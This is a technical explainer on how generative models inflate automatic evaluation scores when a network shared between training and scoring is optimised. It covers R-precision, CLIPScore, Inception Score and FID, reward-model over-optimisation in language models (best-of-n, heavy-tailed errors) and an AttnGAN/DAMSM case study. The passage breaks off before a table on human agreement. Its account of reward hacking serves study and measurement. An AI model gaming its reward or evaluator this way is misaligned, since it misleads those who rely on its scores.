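# Gaming automatic evaluation metrics by training generative models against the components that compute them

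## How generated outputs are scored, and how a scorer can also be part of training

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that produces new images, text or speech. People can judge its output, but their ratings are slow to collect and unstable. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) found that their annotators rated generated images far more harshly after getting feedback on their mistakes. Researchers therefore grade most generators automatically, usually with a scorer, which consists of a second neural network and a formula that turns that network's outputs into one number.

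The networks inside scorers can also help train generators. For example, a network that predicts whether a picture fits a caption can be used to score a finished generator or to supply the training signal for one. A network, or part of one, that is used for both scoring and training is a shared component. When a generator is trained and scored with a shared component, its score can rise more than its outputs improve.

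### Weights, gradients and feature vectors

A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a designer chooses a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

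Gradients also pass through chains of networks. If a generator's image goes into a second network whose output goes into the loss, the gradient runs back through the second network to the image's pixels, and from there to the generator's weights. This works even if the second network is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the design behind most of the early cases, the second network is a discriminator. It learns to separate real images from generated ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classes as real.

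An encoder is a network that turns an image, a text or a sound into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers also known as features. Researchers mostly reuse encoters from other tasks. For example, Inception-v3 is an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Without its final classification step, it turns any image into 2,048 numbers. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors.

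The usual measure of "similar" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. Vectors at right angles give 0.

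### Four common scores

R-precision is a retrieval test, meant to measure whether a generated image matches its caption. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*, brought it into text-to-image work because the Inception Score, which they also reported, takes no account of the caption. In document search, a query has R relevant documents, r of them turn up among the top R results, and R-precision is r/R. In the image version the query is a generated image, and the candidates are its own caption and 99 randomly chosen wrong ones. R is therefore 1, and each image either retrieves its caption or fails. If $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $t_i$ that of its caption and $t_{ij}$ those of the wrong captions, then over $N$ images

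$$\text{R-precision}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\cos(v_i,t_i)>\max_{j}\cos(v_i,t_{ij})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Blind guessing gives 1%. Xu and colleagues used 30,000 images, and took the vectors from their own Deep Attentional Multimodal Similarity Model (DAMSM), an image encoder and a text encoder that they had trained on real captioned images. Others have since changed the network: Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021), in *TISE*, compute R-precision with CLIP.

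CLIPScore began as a grade for captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to judge machine-written descriptions of photographs without human-written ones to compare them with. For a caption vector $c$ and an image vector $v$ they defined

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\cdot\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

The factor 2.5 only stretches the scale, since the cosines they observed ran from about 0 to 0.4. Their network was ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. Text-to-image researchers reversed the test, so the formula is now intended to measure how well an image fits a fixed caption. Some later papers also use a different scale. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) replaces 2.5 with 100, while *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) reports the plain cosine times 100 from a larger CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. A cosine of 0.30 becomes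 0.75 on the original scale and 30 on the newer ones. The choice of CLIP matters more than the scale, which is easy to convert, because readers who don't know which CLIP was used cannot tell whether the scorer also had a part in training.

The Inception Score is meant to measure whether images show recognisable objects and whether the set as a whole is varied. Salimans and colleagues ran the Inception classifier on every generated image $x$ to get $p(y\mid x)$, the probabilities of the possible labels $y$. Averaging these over all the images gives $p(y)$. The score is

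$$\text{IS}=\exp\!\left(\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k p(y_k\mid x)\log\frac{p(y_k\mid x)}{p(y_k)}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over images. The inner sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one image's label probabilities lie from the average. It is large when single images get confident labels and the labels differ from image to image. If every image gets the same probabilities the score is 1, and if the classifier is certain about every image and the labels spread evenly over K classes, it is K. Salimans and colleagues recommended about 50,000 images, since a small sample says little about variety. They also remarked that the formula is close to a training objective already in use for another model, CatGAN, and that they had less success when they trained with such an objective. So the idea of a score doubling as a loss was there from the start.

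No real images enter the Inception Score. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, saw this as its main drawback and proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is meant to measure how closely generated images, as a population, resemble real ones. They passed both sets through Inception-v3, read off the last pooling layer (the 2,048 numbers described above), and summarised each set by its mean and its covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. With $m, C$ for the generated images and $m_w, C_w$ for the real ones,

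$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature the formula shrinks to the squared difference of the two means plus the squared difference of the two standard deviations. Lower is better, and 0 means that the means and covariances agree exactly. That is weaker than saying that the images are equally good, because two populations can share a mean and a covariance and differ in everything else.

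### Five ways to share a component

What mainly separates the ways of sharing is whether the scorer's gradient reaches the output.

The most direct way is to put the scorer's weights into the training loss. The gradient reaches the output and continues into the generator's weights, so every image that the generator makes afterwards carries the effect. AttnGAN is the first clear case. Its generator minimised

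$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_G+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAMSM}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the ordinary GAN loss, the second term is a caption-matching loss from the same DAMSM that computed R-precision, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The formula of the score can go into the loss too, as it does in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), where the Fréchet distance is itself the quantity that training minimises.

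Guidance leaves the generator's weights alone and applies the gradient to one sample at a time. It suits diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the rule for steering with a classifier:

$$\tilde\mu=\mu+w\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance that the generator predicts for the next step, $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, and the last factor is the direction in which the classifier's confidence in the label $y$ grows fastest. A larger $w$ steers the image more strongly in that direction. *GLIDE* (2021), a text-to-image diffusion model, replaces the classifier with CLIP and steers the image towards a closer match with the caption. The steering network must work on noisy images, so it may be a specially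 trained variant of the scoring network rather than an exact copy. The popular alternative, classifier-free guidance, needs no scorer. It compares the generator's own predictions with and without the condition, and *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that its steps therefore cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier.

A scorer can also choose among finished samples. The first DALL-E, the text-to-image model of *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), drew 512 candidate images per caption by default, and a pretrained CLIP-style contrastive model ranked them by how well they matched the caption. No gradient reaches the output, but the average score still goes up if the same model does the grading, because the low-ranked candidates are discarded before the test. Choosing among training runs works the same way on a larger scale. In the paper that introduced FID, Heusel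 and colleagues tuned learning rates and chose when to stop training largely by watching FID, then reported FID as the result.

Sharing is harder to spot when the training signal and the evaluation score have different names and formulas but use the same pretrained features. For example, *Human Preference Score* (2023) describes the widely used aesthetic predictor, which rates how attractive an image looks, as a CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder with a small network added on top. If a trainer uses this predictor as a reward model, meaning a scorer whose output the generator is trained to maximise, and then reports CLIPScore from the same CLIP model, both scores depend on one image encoder. A discriminator that takes its image features from a frozen pretrained encoder creates the same overlap if the metric also uses that encoder. In these cases, the gradient that reaches the output comes from the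 reward or the discriminator, not from the evaluation formula, although the shared features shape it. Some reinforcement learning methods use only the value of the reward, so no gradient passes through the features.

AttnGAN has this overlap as well. DAMSM's image encoder is built on a frozen Inception-v3 and takes its whole-image features from the last pooling layer, the same layer FID uses. The shared part can also be an object detector. Dinh and colleagues found that the generator CPGAN and the metric Semantic Object Accuracy, which checks whether the objects named in a caption appear in the picture, both use the same pretrained YOLO-v3.

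The weakest connection between a scorer and a generator is a shared text encoder that only supplies the generator's input. Many text-to-image models read the prompt through CLIP's text encoder, and CLIPScore may use the same encoder. No gradient from the score reaches the generator, but *SelfEval* (2023) hypothesises that the images still keep some residue of the encoder and that the same CLIP then scores them higher. *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (2023) dismisses this worry for its own experiment because the text encoder only produces prompts there and CLIPScore plays no part in training. This means that nothing optimised the score, but a residue could still arrive through the input alone, so whether one exists has to be measured.

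### Gaming, inflation and two other faults

Gaming is optimisation that raises a score more than it raises the quality the score is meant to measure. It need not be intentional, since ordinary training against a loss can produce it. Inflation is the part of the rise that no gain in quality explains. Suppose a change in training lifts R-precision by 40 points, and a real improvement in how well the images fit their captions accounts for 15 of them. The inflation is then 25 points. A component shared by training and scoring is therefore a reason to check the score, though some or all of the rise may reflect better quality. Researchers cannot measure quality directly, so they estimate the split from human ratings or from a held-out scorer, one that played no part in training, steering or selecting the generator.

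Some metrics are poor before anyone optimises them. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image models, reports a correlation of only 0.42 between CLIPScore and human quality scores. Over five rounds of editing, the average CLIPScore rose from 3.0 to 3.2 on the study's scale, while the human scores fell by 44.2% on average. Such weaknesses can come from the network behind the metric, and *EMoE* (2025) notes that CLIPScore and FID are both open to biases inherited from CLIP and Inception. Dinh and colleagues found a fault in the Inception Score using a benchmark of bird pictures. They built a generator whose images were plainly unrealistic, yet it scored 5.12 against 4.78 for their best proper model. They attributed this to the metric's classifier, whose stated confidence did not match its accuracy. After they corrected the confidence levels, the unrealistic images scored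 13.05 and the proper model 15.13. Optimising a generator for the uncorrected score could well lead it to exploit this fault.

The remaining fault is leaked test data, which means that the generator or the scorer was trained on the test material. Hessel and colleagues worried about this for CLIP because its training set covers so much of the web, so they assembled 250 personal photographs that had never been online to confirm that CLIPScore still tracked human judgement. The original form of FID has a version of the problem because Heusel and colleagues compared generated images with the training set itself. A generator that merely reproduced its training images would get a distance near 0 with any encoder, but comparing its output with new real images would expose the copying. Gaming, by contrast, still inflates scores on new prompts as long as the same scorer grades the results, so it helps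 to check them with a different scorer.

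## Why optimising a score raises it faster than the quality behind it

A second scorer is a useful check because no scorer measures quality exactly. Write the score of one output as

$$S = Q + E$$

where $Q$ is the output's quality, in the units of the score, and $E$ is the scorer's error, the amount by which it rates this output too high or too low. Over everything a generator produces, the errors may average out to zero. Among the outputs with the highest scores they don't, because a high $E$ lifts an output to the top just as a high $Q$ does. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value.

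Suppose that $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A generator draws 100 samples and keeps the one with the highest $S$. The variances add, so $S$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+0.25}\approx 1.118$. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score at about 2.80. Quality and error contribute to it in proportion to their variances:

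$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,S=0.8\,S$$

So quality has risen by 2.24, and the other 0.56 is inflation.

If a second scorer with an independent error of the same size grades the winner, its error still averages zero because the selection did not depend on it. The second scorer therefore gives an average of 2.24, which reveals the whole 0.56 of inflation. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer's error on the winner averages 0.28, so it gives an average of 2.52 and reveals only half of the inflation. The same arithmetic applies when the training scorer and the evaluation scorer share an encoder.

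In this model, more optimisation always raises quality. The highest-scoring of 10 samples has an average score of 1.72 and an average quality of 1.38. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 4.31 and 3.45. In both cases, error accounts for a fifth of the rise in score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derived the same relation and pointed out that it must be incomplete, because quality eventually fell in the paper's experiments.

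### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring that fall with human raters would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on real human preferences. It compared pairs of answers from a language model. Gao and colleagues took 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised against the small models' scores and treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

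They optimised using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one that the small scorer rates highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and original distributions of answers. For best-of-n, this is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for n = 100.

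The small scorer's rating kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then declined. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for the early benefit of optimising and $\beta$ for the damage that later overtakes it, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to n = 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$, so more optimisation was safe. The size of the language model barely changed where the peak came, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

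Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers and to make them worse. This difference reflects how KL divergence measures optimisation more than how risky either method is. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by the small scorer's rating instead, the results looked similar, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between rating and gold score and reached a higher peak gold score.

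Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of this curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for quality, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Khalaf and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with scorers of only 44 million parameters and again found runs in which the gold score rose and then fell. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that choosing among more candidate actions increasingly favours actions whose scores are too high.

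Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how training data affects the scorer, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and recorded the best gold score reached with each scorer. It grew slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in $M$ raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest scorer, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of existing samples, but no trained generator.

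Quality does not always fall when a score is optimised further. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, choosing among up to 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the answers scoring in the top eighth were worse than average, and all six were on the same programming task. Only one of the six showed a clear rise in quality followed by a fall. In three others, selection made the answers worse from the second sample onwards. Larger pools might reveal more failures, because results from 32 samples can't show how good the best of 10,000 would be.

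### What makes quality fall

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example of how a sensible scorer can end up choosing the worst output. A generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each. Their qualities are 0.9 and 0.6 and their scores 0.62 and 0.48, so the scorer ranks them correctly. The third has a probability of 2%, the lowest quality (0.4) and the highest score (0.64). Best-of-n selection then gives these averages:

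| Samples drawn | Score of the winner | Quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four samples, the bad output seldom appears, so selection mostly picks the better of the common outputs. With 100 samples, the bad output appears 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to outputs outside the scorer's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Khalaf and colleagues state that under best-of-n, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove a more qualified result, that average quality changes direction no more often than quality does as the score rises. A single peak therefore follows only if quality first improves and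 then worsens as the score rises.

The size of the rarest errors also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Imagine that half of all outputs are good ($Q=1$) and half are bad ($Q=0$), with errors that don't depend on quality. An output with a score of 4 is either a good one with an error of 3 or a bad one with an error of 4. How strongly this favours the good output depends on the tail. The table gives the share of good outputs at three scores, for errors with a scale of 0.5:

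| Distribution of the error | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (very light tail) | 99.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tail) | 88% | 75% | 53% |

With normal errors, a higher score is always better evidence of quality, but with Laplace errors the evidence stops improving. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and the highest-scoring samples drift back to the 50% that a random choice would give. Gui and colleagues prove these results for any bounded measure of quality, if the error is independent of quality. In their simulations with up to 512 samples, the heaviest tails produced a downturn in every setting.

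Heavy-tailed errors also weaken the KL divergence penalty that trainers often add to keep a model close to its original version. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality, by producing a few outputs with enormous errors slightly more often. Best-of-n is less exposed to this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones, the best-of-n score can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$. This bound does not guarantee that quality rises with the score.

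Even normal errors can cause a fall if they are larger for bad outputs. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose scores are both normal, with means $\mu_c>\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c<\sigma_w$. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

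If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 samples. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.25, it happens at about 7 samples.

It is hard to tell from the scores alone which case applies. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model looked light-tailed on ordinary chatbot text. Yet in Gui and colleagues' programming task, a Starling model of that size was among those that did harm from the second sample on. Their measure of how widely the top scores spread predicted failure poorly, while the scorer's accuracy at ranking answers predicted it well. All these measurements come from reward models for text, so it is still unknown whether the scores of image and speech scorers are light-tailed.

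### Why gradients are riskier than selection

Selecting samples by score can return only what the generator already produces. An output with a probability of one in a billion is very unlikely to turn up among 100 samples, however much the scorer overrates it. Following the scorer's gradient avoids this limit by changing the output itself to raise the score, and many small changes can lead to an output unlike any on which researchers checked the scorer. Backpropagating the gradient into the generator's weights can make such outputs common.

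Besides sampling 16,000 texts, Kwa and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search for word sequences that the Starling model would rate highly. The highest-scoring one had a probability of about $10^{-582}$ under the chatbot, so no feasible amount of sampling would have found it. It scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, so here the search got very far from ordinary text without finding an enormous error in the score. Images are probably easier to exploit, because a gradient can adjust every pixel slightly at once, whereas text consists of separate symbols, for which it can only suggest replacements.

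Encoders add a further weakness because they discard most of their input. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers, which Inception-v3 reduces to 2,048 features. For small changes, this leaves at least 266,155 independent directions in which the pixels can move without affecting the features. The score's gradient is zero in these directions, so it neither pushes the image along them nor corrects damage there. But changing the generator's weights alters many pixels together, so a step that raises the score can also spoil something the features ignore. $Q$ then falls while $S$ stays up, so $E$ grows. The visible noise that lowers FID shows that features can also misrepresent changes that people notice easily.

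In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on CLIP's score alone, backpropagating through CLIP and the last two denoising steps. They also tracked three other scores: ICT, which also rates how well an image matches its text, and HPS and HP, which predict human preferences. After 200 steps, CLIP's score had risen by 3.40%, while the others had moved by less than 0.3%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.27% and ICT 6.16%, but HPS had dropped by 2.78% and HP by 4.38%. The images may have matched their prompts better, or CLIP and ICT may share some errors. Either way, the drop in both preference scores suggests that the images had become less attractive.

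Gao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much worse the problem gets when gradients pass through the scorer, because their reinforcement learning method used only the value of the score. The method could move the model far from the original over many updates, but it had to find each highly rated answer by sampling.

### When sharing a component is harmless

Sharing does little damage if the scorer's error is small. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for $E$ in the opening example, the best of 100 samples has a score of 2.52, and only about 0.02 of that is inflation. But the error has to be small among the high-scoring outputs that optimisation favours. In best-of-100 selection, 63% of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, a region that hardly affects a scorer's average accuracy. Ba and colleagues also trained on four scorers at once and removed any that a vision-language model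 judged to be corrupting the images. They removed HPS after 200 steps and CLIP after 600. ICT and HP, which predicted human preferences with about 88% accuracy against 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP, caused no visible problems up to step 800. Accuracy is evidently not the only factor, since HPS failed before the less accurate CLIP.

Weak optimisation is also fairly safe. In the opening example, keeping the better of two samples inflates the score by only 0.13. Stopping training early also keeps optimisation weak, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a KL penalty worked no better than early stopping. Ba and colleagues tested the best checkpoint of a CLIP-only run on a standard set of prompts. Its CLIP score was 5.4% higher than the original model's and its HPS score was 2.1% higher, while five other scores differed by less than 0.3%. Stopping in time had avoided the damage, although the CLIP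 score still rose more than any other.

Soft best-of-n, which picks at random among the candidates with better odds for higher scores, can help too. On the six failing pairings in Gui and colleagues' study, it raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points over ordinary best-of-32, but capping the number of samples did equally well. In the robotics study, soft selection was only modestly useful because the best setting depended on the type of error.

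Optimisation cannot inflate a score that does not influence the output. If no gradient from the scorer reaches the generator and nobody uses the score to choose samples, settings or training runs, nothing favours outputs with a high $E$. Any bias from a shared text encoder that only reads the prompt is therefore fixed, and further training won't enlarge it by optimising for the score.

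## A text-image encoder used both as a training loss and as the score

AttnGAN trains its generator against DAMSM, the same model that computes its R-precision. This links training to the score much more closely than using a text encoder only to read the prompt would. Other researchers later rescored generators of this kind with CLIP, which was not used to train them. Comparing the two sets of scores gives a rough estimate of how much R-precision was inflated.

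### How AttnGAN trains and scores with DAMSM

Xu and colleagues began by training DAMSM on real images and their captions. On the image side they trained only the layers that convert the frozen Inception-v3 features into vectors comparable with those of the text. On the text side they trained a recurrent network that reads the caption in both directions and produces one vector for each word and one for the whole sentence. The training task is to match images with captions in a batch of 50 pairs. If $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$ and $t_j$ the vector of caption $j$, the probability that image $i$ belongs to its own caption is

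$$P(t_i\mid v_i)=\frac{\exp\left(10\cos(v_i,t_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}\exp\left(10\cos(v_i,t_j)\right)}$$

and the loss is $-\log P(t_i\mid v_i)$. The full DAMSM loss has three more terms. One covers the reverse task of finding the image that belongs to a caption, and two repeat both tasks at the level of words, comparing each word with the image regions most relevant to it.

Xu and colleagues then used the trained DAMSM to compute a loss for the generator. AttnGAN generates an image in stages of increasing resolution, and they applied the DAMSM loss to the output of the last stage, weighted by $\lambda$ relative to the ordinary GAN loss. They kept DAMSM frozen because training it further alongside the generator brought no improvement.

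Finally, they computed R-precision from the same whole-image and whole-sentence cosines as in the formula above, so the loss is close to a smooth version of the score. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.5 with its own caption and 0.3 with each of the 49 wrong captions in a batch. The image already retrieves its caption, but $P$ is only 13% and the loss is 2.03. Raising the correct caption's cosine to 0.8 lifts $P$ to 75% and cuts the loss to 0.29. Training therefore keeps widening the margin after the image retrieves its caption, which makes success against a new set of wrong captions more likely.

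A generator can game the score even though the test captions are new to it. If DAMSM scores patches of the right colour too highly, for example, a generator that learned to paint such patches in training will also get higher scores on new captions.

Xu and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species:

| Generator | λ | Inception Score | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
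| Two stages, no DAMSM | none | 3.98 | 10.37% |
| Two stages | 0.1 | 4.19 | 16.55% |
| Two stages | 1 | 4.35 | 34.96% |
| Two stages | 5 | 4.35 | 58.65% |
| Two stages | 10 | 4.29 | 63.87% |
| Three stages | 5 | 4.36 | 67.82% |

The first row does not isolate the effect of the loss, because that generator also used a different text encoder for its captions. The next four rows differ only in $\lambda$, and R-precision almost quadruples across them. Xu and colleagues took this as evidence that the loss makes images fit their captions better.

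That may well be true, but we can't tell from the table how much of the rise is real, because its only measure of how well images match their captions is computed with DAMSM. The Inception Score stays at 4.35 while R-precision gains almost 24 points, but this doesn't settle the question, because the Inception Score is computed without the captions and would also stay flat if the images really did match them better. Xu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by raising it until the Inception Score on validation data began to drop, which limits the damage to image quality but not the inflation in R-precision. For COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects, this procedure led to a $\lambda$ of 50 and an R-precision of 85.47%.

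### A generator trained without DAMSM as a control

Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found that most text-to-image generators were trained directly on a loss from DAMSM, the same encoder that computed their R-precision. They worried that a generator designed without DAMSM would look worse on R-precision, and that designers would have to add the loss to compete. They therefore ran the same retrieval test with CLIP's encoders and called the result CLIP-R-Precision.

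The comparison covers three GANs. DM-GAN generates an initial image and refines it with a memory module, while ControlGAN uses word-level attention and a word-level discriminator. Both train with the DAMSM loss. DF-GAN generates the image in one stage and trains without that loss, so it can serve as a control.

The main purpose of the benchmark was to test unfamiliar combinations of words. Park and colleagues retrained all three generators on birds (CUB) and flowers (Oxford-102), after removing every image whose captions paired certain adjectives and nouns. One version of each dataset held back colour phrases and the other held back shape phrases. The "seen" test captions contain only combinations that also occur in training, the "unseen" ones contain a held-back combination, and the "swapped" ones are seen captions with an adjective changed to create one. The table gives all the results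 in per cent:

| Test captions | DM-GAN: R-precision | DM-GAN: CLIP | ControlGAN: R-precision | ControlGAN: CLIP | DF-GAN: R-precision | DF-GAN: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, colour, seen | 64.59 | 53.52 | 56.35 | 39.48 | 32.83 | 29.12 |
| Birds, colour, unseen | 58.82 | 50.71 | 51.00 | 36.71 | 30.50 | 27.74 |
| Birds, colour, swapped | 56.22 | 42.10 | 48.26 | 29.84 | 29.34 | 21.76 |
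| Birds, shape, seen | 65.52 | 56.77 | 56.07 | 38.08 | 28.67 | 26.32 |
| Birds, shape, unseen | 60.90 | 49.89 | 55.63 | 34.69 | 27.82 | 23.84 |
| Birds, shape, swapped | 58.69 | 50.00 | 53.57 | 36.68 | 25.56 | 27.41 |
| Flowers, colour, seen | 63.42 | 52.03 | 49.90 | 39.28 | 42.92 | 40.90 |
| Flowers, colour, unseen | 48.49 | 38.46 | 36.46 | 26.12 | 35.63 | 32.62 |
| Flowers, colour, swapped | 51.71 | 44.68 | 40.32 | 35.41 | 34.82 | 38.31 |
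| Flowers, shape, seen | 61.19 | 49.07 | 56.06 | 33.18 | 41.52 | 43.54 |
| Flowers, shape, unseen | 47.82 | 34.80 | 38.10 | 25.27 | 33.75 | 33.60 |
| Flowers, shape, swapped | 52.05 | 38.16 | 40.29 | 27.47 | 35.43 | 34.33 |

DM-GAN and ControlGAN score lower with CLIP on every set of captions, but that could be because the test with CLIP is harder, regardless of how the generator was trained. DF-GAN, which was trained without a DAMSM loss, is a baseline for the effect of changing the encoder. Averaged over the twelve rows, its score falls by only 1.6 points, while DM-GAN's falls by 10.8 and ControlGAN's by 15.0. Subtracting DF-GAN's drop suggests that DM-GAN's score was inflated by roughly 9 points and ControlGAN's by roughly 13.

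The estimate depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the score, because a higher score has further to fall. On the swapped bird colours, for instance, DM-GAN loses 14.1 points and DF-GAN 7.6, but each loses about a quarter of its score. A change in the generators' ranking is harder to attribute to a more difficult test, because a test that was just harder for all of them would not change the ranking. On the seen flower-shape captions, ControlGAN leads DF-GAN 56.06 to 41.52 with DAMSM but trails it 33.18 to 43.54 with CLIP.

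The two generators swap ranks on all six flower sets, but the swap is not convincing on the three colour sets, where at least one of the two score differences is within the spread that Park and colleagues report. On the bird sets, ControlGAN stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 19–28 points to 8–12.

DM-GAN still ranks first on every set when scored with CLIP. It also has the lowest FID on every set, although FID isn't fully independent of DAMSM, since both use Inception-v3. Much of DM-GAN's advantage therefore looks real. Park and colleagues concluded that the DAMSM loss generally improves retrieval but also biases the generators towards the score that DAMSM computes.

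DF-GAN is an imperfect control. *DSE-GAN* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) indicates that DF-GAN takes its caption features from AttnGAN's pretrained text encoder, so it is still weakly linked to DAMSM through its input. If that link raises the DAMSM scores of its images, DF-GAN's R-precision is slightly too high and the estimates above are slightly too low. The three generators also differ in much more than the loss. DF-GAN's flower images may be better in ways that CLIP detects and DAMSM doesn't, which would change the ranking without any gaming. A cleaner experiment would train one design with and without the DAMSM loss and score both versions with CLIP.

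CLIP-R-Precision also has a weakness, because Park and colleagues adapted CLIP to birds and flowers by fine-tuning it on the whole of each dataset, including the test images. The fine-tuned CLIP retrieved captions for real images slightly better than DAMSM did, at 26.20% against 22.1% for birds and 20.0% against 18.44% for flowers. Using the test images gives none of the three generators an obvious advantage, because none was optimised against CLIP. A larger concern is that CLIP and DAMSM learned from many of the same captioned photographs and may share some errors, in which case CLIP-R-Precision would show only part of the inflation.

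### Whether CLIP agrees better with people

Park and colleagues also claim that CLIP's scores are closer to human judgement than DAMSM's. To test this, they used DM-GAN to generate each image from either a seen caption or its swapped version. They then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the image with both captions and asked which matched better. Five people judged each image, and a caption that $m$ of them chose received a human score of $m/5$. Park and colleagues compared these scores with the similarities computed by DAMSM and CLIP.

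Spearman correlation measures how far two scores put the same items in the same order. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no relation. The last row compares each human judge with the average of the other four:

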